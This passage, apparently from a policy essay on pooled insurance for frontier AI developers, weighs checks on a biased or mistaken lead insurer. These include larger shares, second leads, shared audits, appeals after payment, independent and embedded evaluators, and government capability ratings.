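**A larger share for the lead.** A share above 25% would remove the temptation in both examples above. But 25% of a $2bn policy is $500m, about as much as Trout expects all insurers together to offer one developer. The lead could also pass the risk on, as the banks did. If it took 25% of the policy and reinsured four-fifths of that, its real share would be 5%, well below either threshold. The pool would therefore need to forbid the lead from reinsuring its share.

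Limiting what else the lead earns from the developer would be cheaper. If the developer's business were worth $2m to the lead instead of $6m, any share above 5% would stop the overpayment. The followers could pay the lead's fee themselves and bar it from selling the developer anything else. None of this would help if the lead were simply mistaken.

Lloyd's already requires a second opinion on complex claims. A second lead insurer with a 20% share and no other business with the developer would lose $8m from the $40m overpayment and gain nothing, so it should object. It would also reduce errors if it made its own assessment. Suppose each lead has a 30% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw. The chance that both overlook it is 9% if they work independently, but stays close to 30% if the second only reads the first one's report.

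Two insurers can also overlook the same problem. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing AI agents. The surveys asked different questions of different people, but they suggest that a second underwriter from the same market might repeat the first's mistake. The second lead should probably come from a different background, such as computer security.

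A pool could also have each of five insurers lead on one developer and follow on the other four. Banks do something similar. Cai (2010), in *Competition or Collaboration?*, found that in about seven out of ten syndicated loans, the lead also took part in loans led by its followers. Cai argues that this makes leads more careful, because a lead that neglects its work may lose the benefit of the other leads' work. But in a small group, leads might learn to overlook one another's favours to clients.

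**Audit rights** would let the followers examine the lead's files. A lead that had recorded a claim at $60m but paid $100m would have to explain the difference, so audits should discourage bias. They would also catch some errors, such as a calculation mistake or a test the lead never ran. They would be much less useful against a danger that neither the lead nor the auditor had thought of.

A follower with a 3% share probably wouldn't pay $200,000 for an audit, but 25 followers could split the cost at $8,000 each. The developer might also find it easier to trust one auditor with its secrets than 25 insurers. The followers should secure the right to a shared audit in the contract before they join. Proskauer likewise advises investors in automatic reinsurance at Lloyd's to write their own access to data into their contracts.

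**Appeal after payment.** The pool could pay the developer or its victims at once and let the insurers argue later about who should bear the cost. This would make bias much less attractive. Suppose again that the lead has a 10% share and overpays by $40m to keep a client worth $6m to it. If an appeal could make the lead repay the followers' $36m, about a 6% chance of the followers winning would make the overpayment unprofitable. If the contract limited their recovery to $5m, it would take a 40% chance.

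Few insurers would agree to lead if an honest mistake could cost them $36m. The appeal panel should therefore make the lead repay only if it was careless or put its own interests first. The panel's findings could still help insurers avoid repeating honest errors in later claims. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which turned pooled medical malpractice data into best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. But a frontier AI pool would have few claims to learn from, and an appeal can't undo a catastrophe that followed a bad decision to restore cover.

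### Checks on a mistaken lead

**Independent evaluators.** An honest but mistaken lead needs information or skills it doesn't have. Evaluators with confidential access could read a developer's secret records, test its models, and tell the insurers what they concluded without handing over the evidence. The followers still couldn't check the conclusion themselves, but it would come from somebody who had seen the evidence and didn't depend on the lead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies. Trout, Weil and Dattani, who co-wrote it, all support insuring these companies, so they evidently don't see auditing and insurance as alternatives.

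Weil would prefer that an insurer, rather than the developer, hire the evaluator. But in a pool, an evaluator that depended on the lead insurer for work might tell the lead what it wanted to hear. The followers would do better to hire the evaluator together and receive its report directly.

American car insurers have a similar arrangement. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things. Weil thinks the ratings stay honest because the insurers have money at stake. Insurers also see many crashes, so they have a good chance of discovering a wrong rating. An AI evaluator could be just as honest, but its mistakes could go uncorrected for years.

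A good evaluation could also make a developer complacent. Weil criticises SB 813, a failed California bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved private organisation's standards. Such protection encourages developers to do only what they must to qualify for it. A pool would create the same problem if it treated an evaluator's certificate as proof that a developer had met every safety condition. The pool should use the evaluator's report as evidence and remain free to ask for more.

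In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators are one of the more promising remedies for error. They could watch how staff respond to a warning as it happens, whereas METR had six days at OpenAI after the damage was done. They would also already know the company's systems when the lead had to decide about a restart, which could save weeks.

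But these pledges are voluntary, and neither appears to promise insurers access to the evaluators' findings. A pool could make that access a condition of cover. It should also replace the evaluators from time to time, because people who work beside a developer's staff for years may come to share the staff's assumptions.

Illinois SB 315 makes audits a legal duty, which a developer can't simply drop when it becomes inconvenient, as it could a pledge. How much the audits would help followers depends on whether insurers can read the full results and on what the auditor examines. An auditor that only checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan might catch a careless company, but it wouldn't discover that the plan was inadequate.

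The summary scores that Trout and colleagues want from classified government tests could also help a mistaken lead insurer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI models as tools of "global and national strategic consequence", so governments will probably keep many details of these tests secret. They might still tell a pool whether a model's ability to help with weapons was low, medium or high.

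If the lead believed that a model was harmless but the government rated its ability as high, the rating could correct the lead's error. A biased lead couldn't hide the rating if every follower received it too. But the rating would be a poor guide to the chance of a loss, because a highly capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a moderately capable one that anybody can download.

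The pool could therefore use the ratings to decide when to reassess a developer, but not to set the price. Weil suggests that insurers reassess a developer when it starts training a new frontier model or lets the public download one. A change in the government's rating could be another trigger. The lead would then have to examine the developer again before the cover continued, and the followers would know to ask what it had found.
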